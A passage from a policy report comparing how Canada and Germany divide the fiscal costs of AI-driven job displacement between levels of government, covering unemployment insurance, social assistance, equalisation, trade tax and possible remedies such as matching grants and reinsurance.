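Canada's 1867 constitution gave the provinces power over "property and civil rights", which covers most private law, including employment and insurance contracts. During the 1930s Depression, towns and provinces therefore had to support the unemployed, with irregular federal help. Parliament passed a national unemployment insurance act in 1935, and the government asked the courts whether Parliament had the power to pass it.

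Four of the six Supreme Court judges who heard the case found the federal unemployment insurance act invalid, and the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, upheld their decision (Lord Atkin, 1937, *Attorney-general Of Canada v. Attorney-general Of Ontario And Ors*). As Canadian Course Readings' *Attorney General of Canada v. Attorney General of Ontario* summarises, the Privy Council held that the act was in substance an insurance law that changed the civil rights of employers and employees, and that Ottawa couldn't make it valid by calling the contributions a tax. Atkin also rejected an argument based on the severity of unemployment, because Parliament had meant the scheme to be permanent.

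In late 1937, Prime Minister Mackenzie King asked the provinces to consent to a constitutional amendment, the only remaining option. Alberta, New Brunswick and Quebec withheld consent at first, but all nine provinces had agreed by 1940.

The amendment took a power from the provinces but also relieved them of an expense. Relief payments had wrecked local finances, and Alberta had defaulted on its debt in 1936. A province that insured workers on its own would have had to charge its employers a contribution that competitors in neighbouring provinces didn't pay. The war also helped, because with jobs plentiful a new fund could collect contributions for years before it paid out much, and because governments feared mass unemployment when the soldiers came home. In Quebec, voters had replaced a government that closely guarded provincial powers.

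The amendment added only "unemployment insurance" to the list of federal powers. A royal commission had recommended in May 1940 that Ottawa support all unemployed people who were able to work, insured or not. Talks on the commission's wider plan collapsed in January 1941, so people without insurance remained a provincial responsibility.

### What stayed with the provinces

Provincial employment law covers more than nine in ten Canadian workers. The federal government regulates employment in banks, airlines and telecommunications, but not in most insurance companies. If an insurer in Ontario laid off 100 claims handlers at once, Ontario law would entitle them to eight weeks' notice. The provinces also run schools and most of higher education, where the handlers could retrain.

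A person harmed by AI usually sues under provincial law, even if the company is in a federally regulated industry. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligence and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers.

That case was easy to prove because the passenger had a screenshot. Someone injured by a faulty diagnostic system would have to show what went wrong inside it. Quebec's Civil Code makes manufacturers liable for safety defects without proof of carelessness, but it is less clear how far this covers software. In the other provinces, victims without a contract generally have to prove negligence. Ottawa can therefore promote the same AI system across the country while victims' chances of compensation depend on where they live.

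### From Employment Insurance to social assistance

Suppose one of the Ontario handlers earned C$70,000 a year. She applies to the federal Employment Insurance programme (EI), which replaces 55% of earnings, up to C$729 a week in 2026. That maximum is a little over half her old pay.

To qualify for regular benefits, a worker normally needs 420 to 700 hours of insured work in the past year, with fewer hours required where unemployment is high. Benefits last 14 to 45 weeks. Someone who worked full time all year gets at least 36 weeks, and the full 45 where unemployment is above 10%.

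Workers and employers pay for EI through premiums. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, cites a forecast of C$29.4 billion in EI spending for 2025. Workers paid C$1.63 per C$100 of insured earnings in 2026, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *HUMA committee briefing binder* (2026), notes prepared for the jobs minister. Employers pay 1.4 times as much. Unlike in the United States, an employer's rate doesn't rise when it lays people off.

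The federal government sets premiums to balance the EI account over seven years. If AI displaced 100,000 people who each drew C$600 a week for 30 weeks, EI would pay out C$1.8 billion. Recovering that over seven years would add about 1.4 cents to the workers' rate of C$1.63 per C$100 of insurable earnings, or at most C$10 a year per worker. A province with many insurance companies would not have to raise its own payroll taxes or borrow to pay these benefits, as a US state might.

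When EI runs out, the cost of income support shifts to the province. The handler can then apply for Ontario Works, Ontario's social assistance program. In 2025 it paid a single adult without a disability at most C$733 a month, about what EI pays in a week. Applicants with more than C$10,000 in savings generally don't qualify, and the province counts a partner's income. Many people who use up their EI therefore get nothing from the province at first and live on savings or a partner's wages.

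The table shows roughly what her job loss costs each government if she draws EI for 40 weeks, lives on savings for the rest of the first year and then goes on social assistance. It leaves out administrative costs and the tax she pays on her benefits.

| | Federal government | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| First year, benefits | C$29,200 | C$0 |
| First year, lost income tax | C$7,300 | C$3,900 |
| Each later year, social assistance | C$0 | C$8,800 |
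| Each later year, lost income tax | C$7,300 | C$3,900 |

Ottawa bears about 90% of the cost in the first year but only 37% in each later year. Its share is higher if the worker has children, because the federal child benefit rises when family income falls.

This kind of division gives each government a reason to move people onto the other's program. In the 1980s, some provinces gave welfare recipients temporary jobs that lasted just long enough to qualify them for federal insurance. Ottawa tightened the insurance rules in the 1990s, and the ratio of insurance recipients to unemployed people fell from more than 80% in 1989 to just over 40% in 1997. Changes in the kinds of unemployment explain part of that fall, but the stricter rules also left the provinces responsible for more people.

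Ottawa can also loosen the rules, as it did in 2025 when US tariffs threatened Canadian jobs. It gave long-serving workers up to 20 extra weeks, for a maximum of 65, and let people draw benefits before they had used up their severance pay. Employment and Social Development Canada expected the severance change to affect 1.4 million claims, about the number of regular claims in all of 2023–24. That suggests workers did not have to prove that tariffs had cost them their jobs, so people displaced by AI could probably use these measures too. The measures were due to end in April 2026. The episode fits the prediction that a central government will respond to a sudden national shock, but it is little evidence of how one would respond to a slow shock.

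### Training money that does not follow unemployment

Ottawa pays for most retraining, and the provinces provide it. Under bilateral labour market agreements, the federal government transfers C$2.9 billion a year to the provinces and territories, funded by Employment Insurance premiums and general taxes. The programmes serve about 800,000 people a year, an average of roughly C$3,600 each.

Ottawa saves money when a province quickly retrains an EI recipient, which is a good reason for Ottawa to pay for the training. By its own estimate, Employment and Social Development Canada spends about C$1 billion a year less on EI because of training. Those savings cover only a third of the cost, so the rest of the return has to come from trainees' higher earnings.

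The agreements work less well when unemployment rises. According to the department's notes, EI benefits adjust automatically to unemployment but training money does not. If the number of people who need retraining doubled, the money per person would halve unless Ottawa decided to increase funding.

Ottawa let a top-up of C$625 million a year lapse in March 2024, despite the provinces' objections. In 2025 it promised C$570 million over three years for 66,000 workers affected by tariffs and market shifts. That averages C$190 million a year, less than a third of the lapsed top-up.

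### Transfers that miss a slow shock

Under the Canada Assistance Plan, Ottawa matched what provinces spent on social assistance from 1966 to 1996, although from 1990 it limited the growth of its payments to the three richest provinces. Adding 10,000 single adults to Ontario Works today would cost about C$88 million a year, half of which Ottawa would have paid under the plan's original terms.

The successor to that plan, the Canada Social Transfer, gives every province the same amount per resident and grows by 3% a year. It was worth C$17.4 billion in 2025–26 and also supports higher education and child care. The transfer doesn't change when more people need assistance, so Ontario would pay the whole C$88 million.

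Equalization, worth C$26.2 billion in 2025–26, helps provinces with weak tax bases. Ottawa bases payments on what each province could raise at average tax rates, which is close to what Musgrave proposed in 1961. A province that lost many well-paid jobs to AI could get more, but the formula doesn't count its higher welfare costs. The formula also uses old data, so a loss of revenue in 2027–28 would first affect payments in 2029–30, and then only at half weight. Total payments grow with the national economy, so they would not rise just because every province lost revenue at once. A rich province such as Alberta might get nothing even after heavy losses.

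The Fiscal Stabilization Program compensates provinces for sudden losses of revenue. A province qualifies if its revenue from sources other than natural resources falls by more than 5% in one year for economic reasons. In 2020 Ottawa raised the limit on payments from C$60 to about C$170 per resident and indexed the limit to economic growth.

Suppose a province of 5 million people collects C$40 billion a year in revenue and AI reduces this by 8% in one year. The province bears the first C$2 billion of the loss and can claim the other C$1.2 billion, but a cap of C$170 per resident limits the payment to C$850 million. If revenue instead fell by 4% a year for five years, the province would end up collecting 18% less and the programme would pay nothing.

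### What Ottawa does to speed adoption

Canada appointed its first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, in May 2025. On June 4, 2026 the government published Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Its main target is to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, added up the money. The larger items for business include:

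- C$700 million to give smaller companies affordable computing power
- C$500 million for regional agencies that help companies adopt AI
- C$500 million to invest in growing Canadian technology companies

The strategy also relies on C$500 million in financing from the state-owned Business Development Bank and more than C$2 billion that Ottawa had already committed to computing capacity.

For workers, the strategy promises training, job placements and better statistics. It proposes no change to EI or social assistance, although it describes entry-level roles as "shrinking". Critics told Global News that the strategy was short on detail (*5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*, 2026).

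Under the November 2026 budget, Ottawa will spend C$1 billion on AI in federal departments while cutting the public service by 10% by 2029, according to *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026). Federal premiums and taxes will cover most of the initial costs of any layoffs, but Ontario and Quebec, where many federal employees live, may have to support those who don't find work. *Budget 2026* (Department of Finance Canada, 2026) also includes a "Productivity Mega Deduction" to encourage investment. Unifor, Canada's largest private-sector union, responded in its own *Budget 2026* (2026) that the business incentives must benefit workers.

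A federal tax deduction usually reduces provincial revenue too, because most provinces calculate corporate tax on the federal definition of taxable income. The 2025 budget's "Productivity Super-Deduction" lets companies write off computers and some other equipment immediately. For every extra C$10 million that a large Ontario insurer deducts in the first year, it pays C$1.5 million less in federal tax and C$1.15 million less to Ontario. Both governments recover much of this later, when the insurer has less left to deduct. Such a deduction applies in Ontario unless the province acts to opt out.

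No general AI law accompanies these incentives. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. It would have penalized companies with fines rather than compensated victims, so its failure didn't take away anyone's right to sue. However, the records it would have required companies to keep could have helped victims prove fault.

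The government has chosen narrower laws instead. It plans to regulate chatbot safety and the use of personal data to set individual prices (Karadeglija, 2026, *New federal AI strategy looks to close ‘adoption gap,’ build public trust*). A privacy bill, C-36, has had its first reading in the House of Commons (AI Governance Tracker, *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*). The federal AI strategy also offers a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI products and C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. None of these measures is comparable to the US campaign against state AI laws.

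### Quebec and Ontario

The two largest provinces have therefore been free to write their own rules. Since September 2023, Quebec has required companies to tell people when software alone makes a decision about them. On request, companies must explain the decision and let the person put their case to an employee who can review it. A homeowner could use these rules to find out why an automated system rejected their storm claim. If a company breaks the province's privacy law deliberately or through gross negligence and causes harm, a court must award at least C$1,000 in punitive damages.

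Ontario's rules are narrower. A 2024 law lets the province regulate how public bodies use AI. Since January 2026, employers with at least 25 staff have had to say in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen applicants. This may alert a rejected applicant to possible discrimination, but it doesn't make discrimination much easier to prove.

Quebec also promotes AI with its own money. In its 2025 budget, it redirected a tax credit for software companies towards products that make substantial use of AI. If these products displace office workers in Quebec, the province loses income tax, and federal insurance pays the workers' first benefits. Quebec bears almost none of the cost if the products displace workers in Ontario.

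### Who falls outside the insurance

If extra revenue from AI were divided the way Canadian tax revenue is now, Ottawa would get 54% of it. In the handler's case, Ottawa's share of the total cost stays above 54% until she has spent about four years on assistance. For insured workers who find another job before then, Ottawa has no budgetary reason to push adoption too fast.

Yet Ottawa wants five times as many businesses to use AI. It may expect the costs to be small. According to Statistics Canada, only 6% of businesses that use AI reported cutting jobs because of it, and 4% reported adding some. At that 6% rate, reaching the 60% target would raise the share of all businesses that have cut jobs because of AI from 0.7% to 3.6%. The rate could change as AI takes over more complex work.

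When people without employment insurance (EI) need income support, the cost goes straight to their families or the province. In 2023–24, 49.6% of unemployed people had paid premiums and met the conditions for benefits, up from 39% in 2019, according to Employment and Social Development Canada. The others include most self-employed people, many people who quit their jobs, and people looking for their first job. A freelance translator who loses her clients to AI may have no claim to regular EI benefits, even if she has paid federal income tax for 20 years.

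Graduates who never get a first job are the hardest group to reach through insurance, since longer benefits for laid-off workers don't help them. If they stay in education, the province pays part of that too. In its strategy, the federal government promises up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements for young people by 2031, but half are to come through two existing programmes, the Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs. An eight-week summer job at 35 hours a week provides 280 insured hours, well short of even the lowest normal threshold for EI.

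## Germany: federal insurance, municipal costs and the rule on who pays

In Canada, the cost of supporting a displaced worker shifts to the province once Employment Insurance ends. In Germany, the federal government keeps paying most of it, and municipalities pay part of the rent. German municipalities ran a record deficit of nearly €32 billion in 2025, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Rekorddefizit der Kommunen von 32 Milliarden Euro* (2026), and they blame federal laws that they have to carry out and help pay for. Germany has written rules on who pays in such cases, so its experience gives some idea of whether those rules work.

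### From insurance to basic income support

Suppose the insurer lays off a German claims handler who is 40, lives alone and earned €48,000 a year. She applies to the Federal Employment Agency for unemployment benefit, which replaces 60% of former take-home pay, or 67% for parents, and gets about €1,600 a month. She needs 12 months of insured work in the past 30 months and can draw the benefit for up to a year. Older workers can draw it for longer, up to two years from age 58.

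Workers and employers each pay 1.3% of wages into the scheme, up to a ceiling. As in Canada, an employer's rate doesn't rise when it lays people off. If the agency runs out of reserves, the federal government lends it money.

After a year, the handler can claim basic income support, a tax-funded benefit for people of working age who can't support themselves. A reform in July 2026 renamed it from Bürgergeld to Grundsicherungsgeld and tightened the rules. A single adult still gets €563 a month plus rent and heating, but a 40-year-old may now keep only €10,000 in savings, compared with €40,000 in the first year under the old rules. If the handler has €25,000, she must now spend €15,000 of it before she qualifies. The reform also limits how much rent the benefit covers in the first year, and people who repeatedly miss appointments can lose the whole benefit. The stricter limits on savings and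 rent save municipalities some money at the claimants' expense.

The federal government pays the €563. Municipalities pay for rent and heating, but the federal government refunds about 63% of this in most Länder, 67% in Baden-Württemberg and 73% in Rhineland-Palatinate. If the handler's rent and heating cost €600 a month, her city pays about €220.

The table shows roughly what her job loss costs each level of government. It leaves out administrative costs and lost social insurance contributions.

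| | Federal government and its insurance fund | Land | Municipality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, benefits | €19,200 | €0 | €0 |
| First year, lost income tax | €2,700 | €2,700 | €900 |
| Each later year, basic income support | €11,300 | €0 | €2,700 |
| Each later year, lost income tax | €2,700 | €2,700 | €900 |

The federal level bears 86% of the cost in the first year and 69% in each later year, compared with 37% for Canada's federal government. Together with the social insurance funds, it would receive about 67% of any extra tax revenue from AI if revenue were divided as it was in 2023. Because this is less than its share of the cost, it has no budgetary reason to push adoption too fast.

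The municipality's share rises from under 4% in the first year to 18% later. If a graduate never finds a first job, or a freelancer without insurance loses her clients, the municipality pays part of the rent as soon as the person qualifies for basic income support.

### Article 104a and the cost of carrying out a law

The federal parliament makes most German law. The Länder carry it out and pass much of the work to their municipalities. Under Article 104a of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the federal government and the Länder each pay for their own tasks. German lawyers take "task" to mean carrying out a law, not passing it, so the federal parliament can create a right to a service and leave the cost to the Länder.

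This arrangement encourages the offices that run a service to keep costs down but, contrary to fiscal equivalence, gives the federal parliament little financial reason to limit what it promises.

The main exception is for cash benefits, where a federal law can make the federal government pay some or all of the cost. It pays the whole parental allowance, for example, and half of the housing benefit for low earners. If it pays half or more, the Länder must follow federal instructions when they run the programme. A 2020 amendment raised this threshold to 75% for housing costs under basic income support, so that the federal government could pay more without taking control. Federal law now caps the federal share of those costs at 74% nationwide.

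The exception does not cover services such as childcare or help for disabled people. To fund these permanently, the federal government usually gives the Länder a larger share of value added tax (VAT). The amount doesn't depend on how much a Land spends on the service, and the Land might not pass all of it on.

Article 104a also requires Bundesrat approval for federal laws that oblige the Länder to provide such benefits at their own expense. The Land governments vote in this chamber, but municipalities, which the constitution treats as part of the Länder, do not.

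### Connexity rules and the childcare case

Municipalities have more protection against their own Land. *Katastrophale Kommunalfinanzen* (Wolowicz, 2026), published by a foundation close to the Left party, reports that most Land constitutions contain a connexity rule, which requires the Land to cover the full cost of any task it assigns to municipalities. If a Land orders its towns to open advice centres for displaced workers, it has to pay for them.

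A funding gap appears when a federal law makes an existing municipal task more expensive. The Land can say that it has assigned no new task, and the federal government can say that it pays only for what it carries out itself.

In childcare, for example, a 2008 federal law promised every child aged one or two a place from August 2013. The federal government expected the expansion to cost €12 billion and offered €4 billion. North Rhine-Westphalia argued that it owed its municipalities nothing, because the new duty came from the federal parliament. A group of cities and counties sued, and in 2010 the Land's constitutional court ruled that the Land itself had made them responsible for childcare and so had to compensate them. In 2012 the Land agreed to pay about €1.4 billion by 2018.

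The connexity rule therefore changed who paid, but only after a lawsuit. The federal parliament still passed similar laws. In 2021 it promised primary school children all-day care, starting with first-year pupils in August 2026. The Bundesrat held up that law until the federal government raised its planned contribution to running costs from €960 million to €1.3 billion a year. The ruling may have made the Länder bargain harder, since they now risked having to compensate their municipalities, but they would have wanted more federal money anyway.

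The federal government is under a different written rule, Article 84 of the Basic Law, which since 2006 has banned it from assigning tasks directly to municipalities. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court used this ban to strike down rules that made municipalities provide school materials, lunches and similar help to poor children. The remedy let each Land decide who provides the help. The benefits continued, but the municipalities gained a stronger claim for compensation from their Land.

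Federal laws have kept adding to municipal costs despite both rules. Grams IT's *Finanzreport 2026* (2026), a blog post about the Bertelsmann Stiftung's municipal finance report, reports that the foundation's expert council traced these costs to childcare, all-day schooling and support for disabled people. Federal funding for these services was late, insufficient or absent. Social and youth services, including childcare, now make up about half of municipal spending, and grants cover only about half of that.

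A connexity rule may also have deterred lawmakers from proposing some laws, which lawsuits can't reveal. The documented effect of these rules is to move money from a Land to its municipalities, sometimes years late. There is much less evidence that they change what the federal parliament decides.

### "Whoever orders, pays"

On June 25, 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the heads of the 16 Land governments agreed to apply the same principle to the federal government (Bundesregierung, *Neuer Geist des föderalen Miteinanders*, 2026). If a new federal benefit law imposes costs above €200 million on the Länder and municipalities, the federal government will cover 80%. It will pay by giving up part of its VAT revenue, and it will get VAT revenue back if a later law saves the other levels money. The agreement has applied since October 1.

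Germany's governing coalition had promised more. Its 2025 agreement, quoted in a Bundestag paper, said that whoever creates or expands a benefit must pay for it, including staff and administration. The Bavarian counties' association (Bayerischer Landkreistag) objects in *Bund-Länder-Einigung zu Kommunalfinanzen* (2026) that a government that pays 80% is still not paying for what it orders. Sharing the cost gives the level of government that runs a service a reason to avoid waste, but the federal government also sets many of the standards that make these services expensive.

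The threshold gives the federal government an incentive to split a reform into several smaller laws, since it could then avoid paying. The lower levels would receive €168 million for a law that costs them €210 million, but nothing for one that costs them €190 million.

In *Gute erste Schritte für die Zukunft, aber noch keine Lösung* (Bundesvereinigung der kommunalen Spitzenverbände, 2026), the three national associations of municipalities welcomed the agreement but listed its limits. The agreement covers only new laws and excludes tax laws. It does little about the current deficit, which the associations put at about €30 billion a year. They want the Länder to pay the remaining 20%, because municipalities are the only level of government with no influence on federal law.

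Governments can also reduce the bill by cutting the benefits. Participants in the June meeting discussed savings in youth services and support for disabled people, and Gordon Schnieder, who chairs the conference of Land leaders, spoke of up to €3 billion in relief for municipalities in 2027. taz's *Belastete Kommunen* (2026) warned that the savings could hurt children, young people and disabled people.

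It is too early to say whether the agreement changes federal decisions. Around the time the agreement took effect, the cities' association complained that a newly agreed reform of long-term care would raise municipal costs (*Städtetag kritisiert Pflegereform als Belastung für Kommunen*, 2026). In December the interior ministers called on the federal government to stop creating new tasks (*Innenministerkonferenz*, Stuttgarter Zeitung, 2026).

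Meanwhile, under a relief law that the Bundestag passed in July, the federal government will pay poorer Länder €250 million a year until 2029 because of their municipalities' short-term debts. That is less than 1% of the annual municipal deficit. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the parliament's research service, note that the money depends on debts at the end of 2024. A town therefore can't get more by borrowing now, although it may still hope for another rescue.

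The agreement would give municipalities almost no protection from the costs of displacement caused by AI. A programme that subsidises AI is not a benefit law, and displaced workers claim basic income support under an existing law. If AI doubled the number of claimants in a city, the city's housing bill would roughly double, but the agreement would provide no extra money. The federal refund of about 63% would still rise with the bill, so that older arrangement protects municipalities better than the new principle does.

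### Promotion by the federal government and the Länder

The federal Hightech Agenda of July 2025 names AI as one of six key technologies and aims for AI to generate 10% of Germany's economic output by 2030. In March 2026 the government added a data centre strategy (Bundesregierung, *Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, 2026). The government also wants to examine whether former power stations and mines could become preferred sites for data centres, according to the law firm GÖRG's *Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026).

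A tax break probably affects ordinary companies more. Businesses can deduct up to 30% of the cost of new equipment in the first year if they buy it between July 2025 and the end of 2027. This lowers tax revenue for the Länder and municipalities too, much as the Canadian deduction does for Ontario, but the German tax break needed the Bundesrat's approval. The federal government agreed to make up the municipalities' losses through VAT and to give the Länder €8 billion over four years to cover part of theirs, according to a decision published by Medienservice Sachsen.

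Article 104a did not require this compensation. The Länder got it because they could have blocked the law, and under the 2026 agreement they will have to bargain again over the next tax break. Their vote protected them better than a written rule on costs would have. But the compensation covered only lost tax revenue, not the cost of supporting workers whom the new equipment might displace.

The Länder also promote AI. *AI Federalism* (Jobin, Güttel and colleagues, 2021) draws on 40 policy documents and reports that all 16 Länder had an AI strategy or a digital strategy. The first Land strategies devoted to AI appeared only after the national one in 2018, and they borrowed some of its language. Bavaria wanted to make Munich a "world-class AI centre", and Hamburg planned chatbots for its public offices. Länder with fewer people and weaker economies tended to publish less.

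Some of these plans have since become large projects. North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter of the €500 million cost of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich that began operating in 2025 and also trains AI models. The federal government paid another quarter and the EU half. Baden-Württemberg supports an AI business park in Heilbronn, although most of the money comes from a private foundation.

With so many governments involved, voters may struggle to tell which one is responsible. Jobin and colleagues cite research showing that overlapping powers let German politicians claim credit for popular policies and shift the blame for unpopular ones.

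### Trade tax: a gain for one town, a loss for another

Municipalities levy a trade tax on business profits. Federal law sets a base rate of 3.5%, which each municipality multiplies by a figure it chooses. A town with a multiplier of 400% taxes profits at 14%.

If a company has offices in several towns, the towns normally divide its tax according to the wages it pays in each, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2024) explain. The split does not depend on where the company earns its profit. When AI replaces staff in one town, that town's share therefore falls.

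Suppose an insurer makes €50 million in profit and pays €40 million in wages at its headquarters and €10 million at a claims centre in another town. Both towns have a multiplier of 400%. The insurer halves the wage bill at the claims centre and spends €2 million a year on AI, so its profit rises by €3 million.

| | Trade tax before | Trade tax after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters town | €5.60 million | €6.60 million | +€1.00 million |
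| Claims centre town | €1.40 million | €0.82 million | −€0.58 million |
| Both towns | €7.00 million | €7.42 million | +€0.42 million |

The two towns together gain, but the one with the layoffs loses 41% of the tax it collects from the insurer and may also have to pay more for rents. The headquarters town gains €1 million without taking any action. This mismatch is between two municipalities, so neither Article 104a nor a connexity rule applies.

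Data centres use a lot of land and electricity but employ few people. Because the tax is divided among towns by wages, the host town gets little of it if the operator's staff work elsewhere. A bill that went to the Bundestag in 2026 would change the formula for data centres. According to the internet industry association eco, the draft would divide 90% of the tax by electrical capacity and 10% by wages. If a town hosted an operator's only data centre and accounted for 5% of the operator's payroll, its share of the tax would rise from 5% to 90.5%.

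The aim is to make residents more willing to accept data centres. Thomas Jarzombek, a junior minister for digital affairs, repeated the promise in December, according to LKZ's *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen* (2026). In a statement published by DStGB (2026), the municipal associations call the new formula only one building block and ask governments to consider payments like those that towns receive for hosting wind and solar farms. Either measure would reward towns that host data centres, but not towns where AI replaces workers.

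A company with few employees can also more easily move its office to a low-tax town. The lowest permitted multiplier, 200%, means a tax rate of 7%. A government bill would raise the minimum to 280%, a tax rate of 9.8%, from 2027, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025).

### Equalisation among the Länder

Germany reduces differences in tax revenue between its Länder more than the United States does between its states. Since 2020 it has done this mainly through VAT. A Land with below-average revenue per resident gets a larger share of VAT, which closes 63% of the gap, and richer Länder get a smaller share. The formula also counts three-quarters of municipal tax revenue. The Bundesrat (2026) published an estimate that the system will redistribute about €20 billion in 2026.

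Federal grants then cover most of the poorest Länder's remaining shortfall. If such a Land loses €100 million of its own tax revenue because of AI, it gets back about €63 million in VAT. Federal grants cover 80% of the other €37 million, leaving the Land only about €7 million worse off. Provisional payments during the year help cover such a loss quickly, whereas a Canadian province waits at least two years for its equalisation payments to adjust.

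German equalisation therefore removes much of the mismatch that hard-hit US states face, at least for Land revenue. However, the formula largely excludes welfare spending, and the money goes to Länder rather than to the towns where people lost their jobs. Each Land has its own system for supporting poorer municipalities. In North Rhine-Westphalia, that support depends partly on how many households receive basic income support, so it would offset some of the losses of the town with the claims centre.

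Equalisation also reduces how much a Land gains from promoting AI. If AI boosts tax revenue by €100 million, a poor Land keeps about €7 million of it and a rich one about €37 million. This is a milder form of the problem that Musgrave described in 1961. Yet every Land promotes AI, which suggests that they do it more for jobs, prestige or votes than for tax revenue.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves much of its enforcement to member states. Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities. In February 2026, the federal cabinet approved a bill that gives the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy. BaFin, the federal financial regulator, covers high-risk AI in banking and insurance.

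Under Article 104a, each level of government pays for its own authorities, so the federal government pays for most of the new enforcement work. The Länder pay for the offices that already inspect machinery and medical devices and will also have to deal with AI in those products.

In 2025, the data protection authorities of the Länder objected to an earlier draft because it gave the federal agency oversight of AI in policing, migration and the courts. They believed the AI Act had given that role to them. If the federal agency inspects AI in a Land's police force, the Land saves money but loses some control over its own administration.

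Municipalities will have costs as users of AI. From December 2027, a city that uses a high-risk AI system to decide who gets benefits has to meet the act's requirements. These come from an EU regulation rather than a federal benefit law, so the agreement of June 2026 presumably won't reimburse the city for the cost of meeting them.

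## Which designs close the gap

Germany's 2026 agreement on benefit laws doesn't cover the costs that municipalities face when the federal government promotes AI. A design meant to close that gap faces four questions:

1. Does it bring the deciding government's share of the costs into line with its share of the gains?
2. Does it encourage waste, or neglect of people out of work?
3. Does it require officials to tell losses caused by AI from other losses?
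4. Would it survive a change of government?

Some designs move money to the governments that bear the costs, and others restrict the central government's power to impose those costs.

### Matching grants

In the earlier invented example, the central government receives 60% of the gains from AI adoption and pays 30% of the costs, so it pushes adoption to twice the best speed. Suppose it must also give lower governments a grant covering a share m of their costs, which are the other 70%. Its own share of the costs becomes 0.3 + 0.7m, which reaches 60% when m is 3/7, or about 43%. It then chooses the best speed, and its net gain is 30 while lower governments gain 20. Without the grant, lower governments lose 60.

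The central government could get the same result by giving lower governments half its gains, for example as a fixed share of tax revenue. It would then have 30% of the gains and 30% of the costs, for a net gain of 15, and lower governments would have a net gain of 35. Nobody would have to measure the costs of adoption, but a state wouldn't get more money if its layoffs rose.

A matching grant rises with need, but only when the need shows up as spending. A grant that matches spending on benefits and retraining would not cover lost tax revenue, which was the larger cost for US state and local governments after the China shock. Germany's equalisation system covers much of the tax revenue that the Länder lose, but US states have nothing similar.

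Under a 43% matching grant, a state still pays 57 cents of each dollar. That gives it a fair reason to be careful, despite the usual objection that states spend other people's money carelessly or relabel old programmes to collect it. If the grant matches all spending on unemployed people, nobody has to prove that AI caused a layoff.

Matching grants are easy to cut, though. Canada's federal government first capped and then ended its match for social assistance. Germany's federal government has kept its refund of municipal housing costs, and raised it in 2020. This may be because German state governments vote on federal laws in the Bundesrat, while Canadian provinces have no such vote.

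A grant changes federal decisions only if legislators also see its cost when they vote. Congress's budget estimators normally assume that a bill leaves total employment and output unchanged. Their cost estimate for an AI tax deduction would therefore leave out the extra grants to states with layoffs.

### Reinsurance for unemployment

Under reinsurance, lower-level governments keep their own unemployment schemes, and a central fund takes over part of the cost once it passes a threshold. In 2018 Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, proposed a European fund that would lend to national schemes in a crisis. Ursula von der Leyen promised a reinsurance scheme when she became Commission president in 2019. But the Commission never proposed a permanent one, and the pandemic loans under SURE took its place.

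Most versions of the fund compare a country's unemployment with its own past. This addresses the main objection from countries that expected to pay, which was that a country with permanently high unemployment would draw money every year. It also makes the fund poorly suited to gradual displacement.

Suppose the fund pays when unemployment is more than 2 percentage points above its average over the previous five years. If unemployment jumps from 4% to 8% in one year and stays there, the fund pays for three years. If it rises from 4% to 8% over ten years, by 0.4 points a year, it is never more than 1.2 points above the average, so the fund never pays. With a ten-year average, the fund would start paying in the eighth year and stop after the tenth.

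The US programme of extended benefits has the same weakness. Its main rule requires the share of insured workers drawing benefits to be at least 5% and at least 20% above its average in the same period of the previous two years. If the share rose from 4% by half a percentage point a year, it would be 5% after two years but would need to be 5.1% to qualify. A year later it would be 5.5% but would need to be 5.7%. A state could wait indefinitely unless it had adopted an optional rule that starts benefits at 6% regardless of earlier levels. In December 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress let states compare unemployment with the previous three years, because it had been high for so long that it no longer counted as a rise over the previous two.

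The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), which never passed, would have replaced some of these rules with one based on a state's total unemployment rate. That rate includes people who don't draw benefits, so it would capture more of the job losses that benefit claims miss. Senator Ron Wyden's October 2026 bill builds on that act. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). A threshold based on the level of unemployment eventually responds to a slow rise, but 8.5% is a level associated with recessions.

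Reinsurance does little to make the central government more careful. If member states pay the contributions, the fund spreads costs among them and the EU institutions still pay almost nothing. Federal taxes fund half of extended benefits, but that money arrives too late to influence a decision to promote AI. Supporters can reply that reinsurance is meant to protect a state from a very bad year, and it does that well.

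### Federal unemployment insurance

A national scheme, like those in Canada and Germany, removes the threshold. Canada needed a constitutional amendment in 1940 to create its scheme. Congress could probably create one by ordinary law, because the Supreme Court upheld federal old-age benefits and the federal unemployment tax in 1937.

If the federal government took over state unemployment benefits, the hypothetical state from the earlier section, with 40,000 office layoffs in a year, would no longer have to borrow up to $138 million, and a bakery there would not pay a surcharge for an insurer's layoffs. Federal incentives would change much less. The takeover would have raised the federal share of the China shock's costs only from 66–76% to 69–78%. Both ranges are above the federal government's 65% share of tax revenue.

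Critics object that states that no longer paid for benefits would have less reason to help people back to work, and might move welfare recipients onto federal insurance, as some Canadian provinces did. A federal agency could also run job placement, as Germany's does, or states could keep paying a small share of each claim. The United States would also lose experience rating, though that matters less when a company replaces most of its staff with software.

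National insurance tends to last because workers feel they have paid for their benefits. Canada's scheme has survived every change of government since 1940, although it shrank in the 1990s.

### Three American bills

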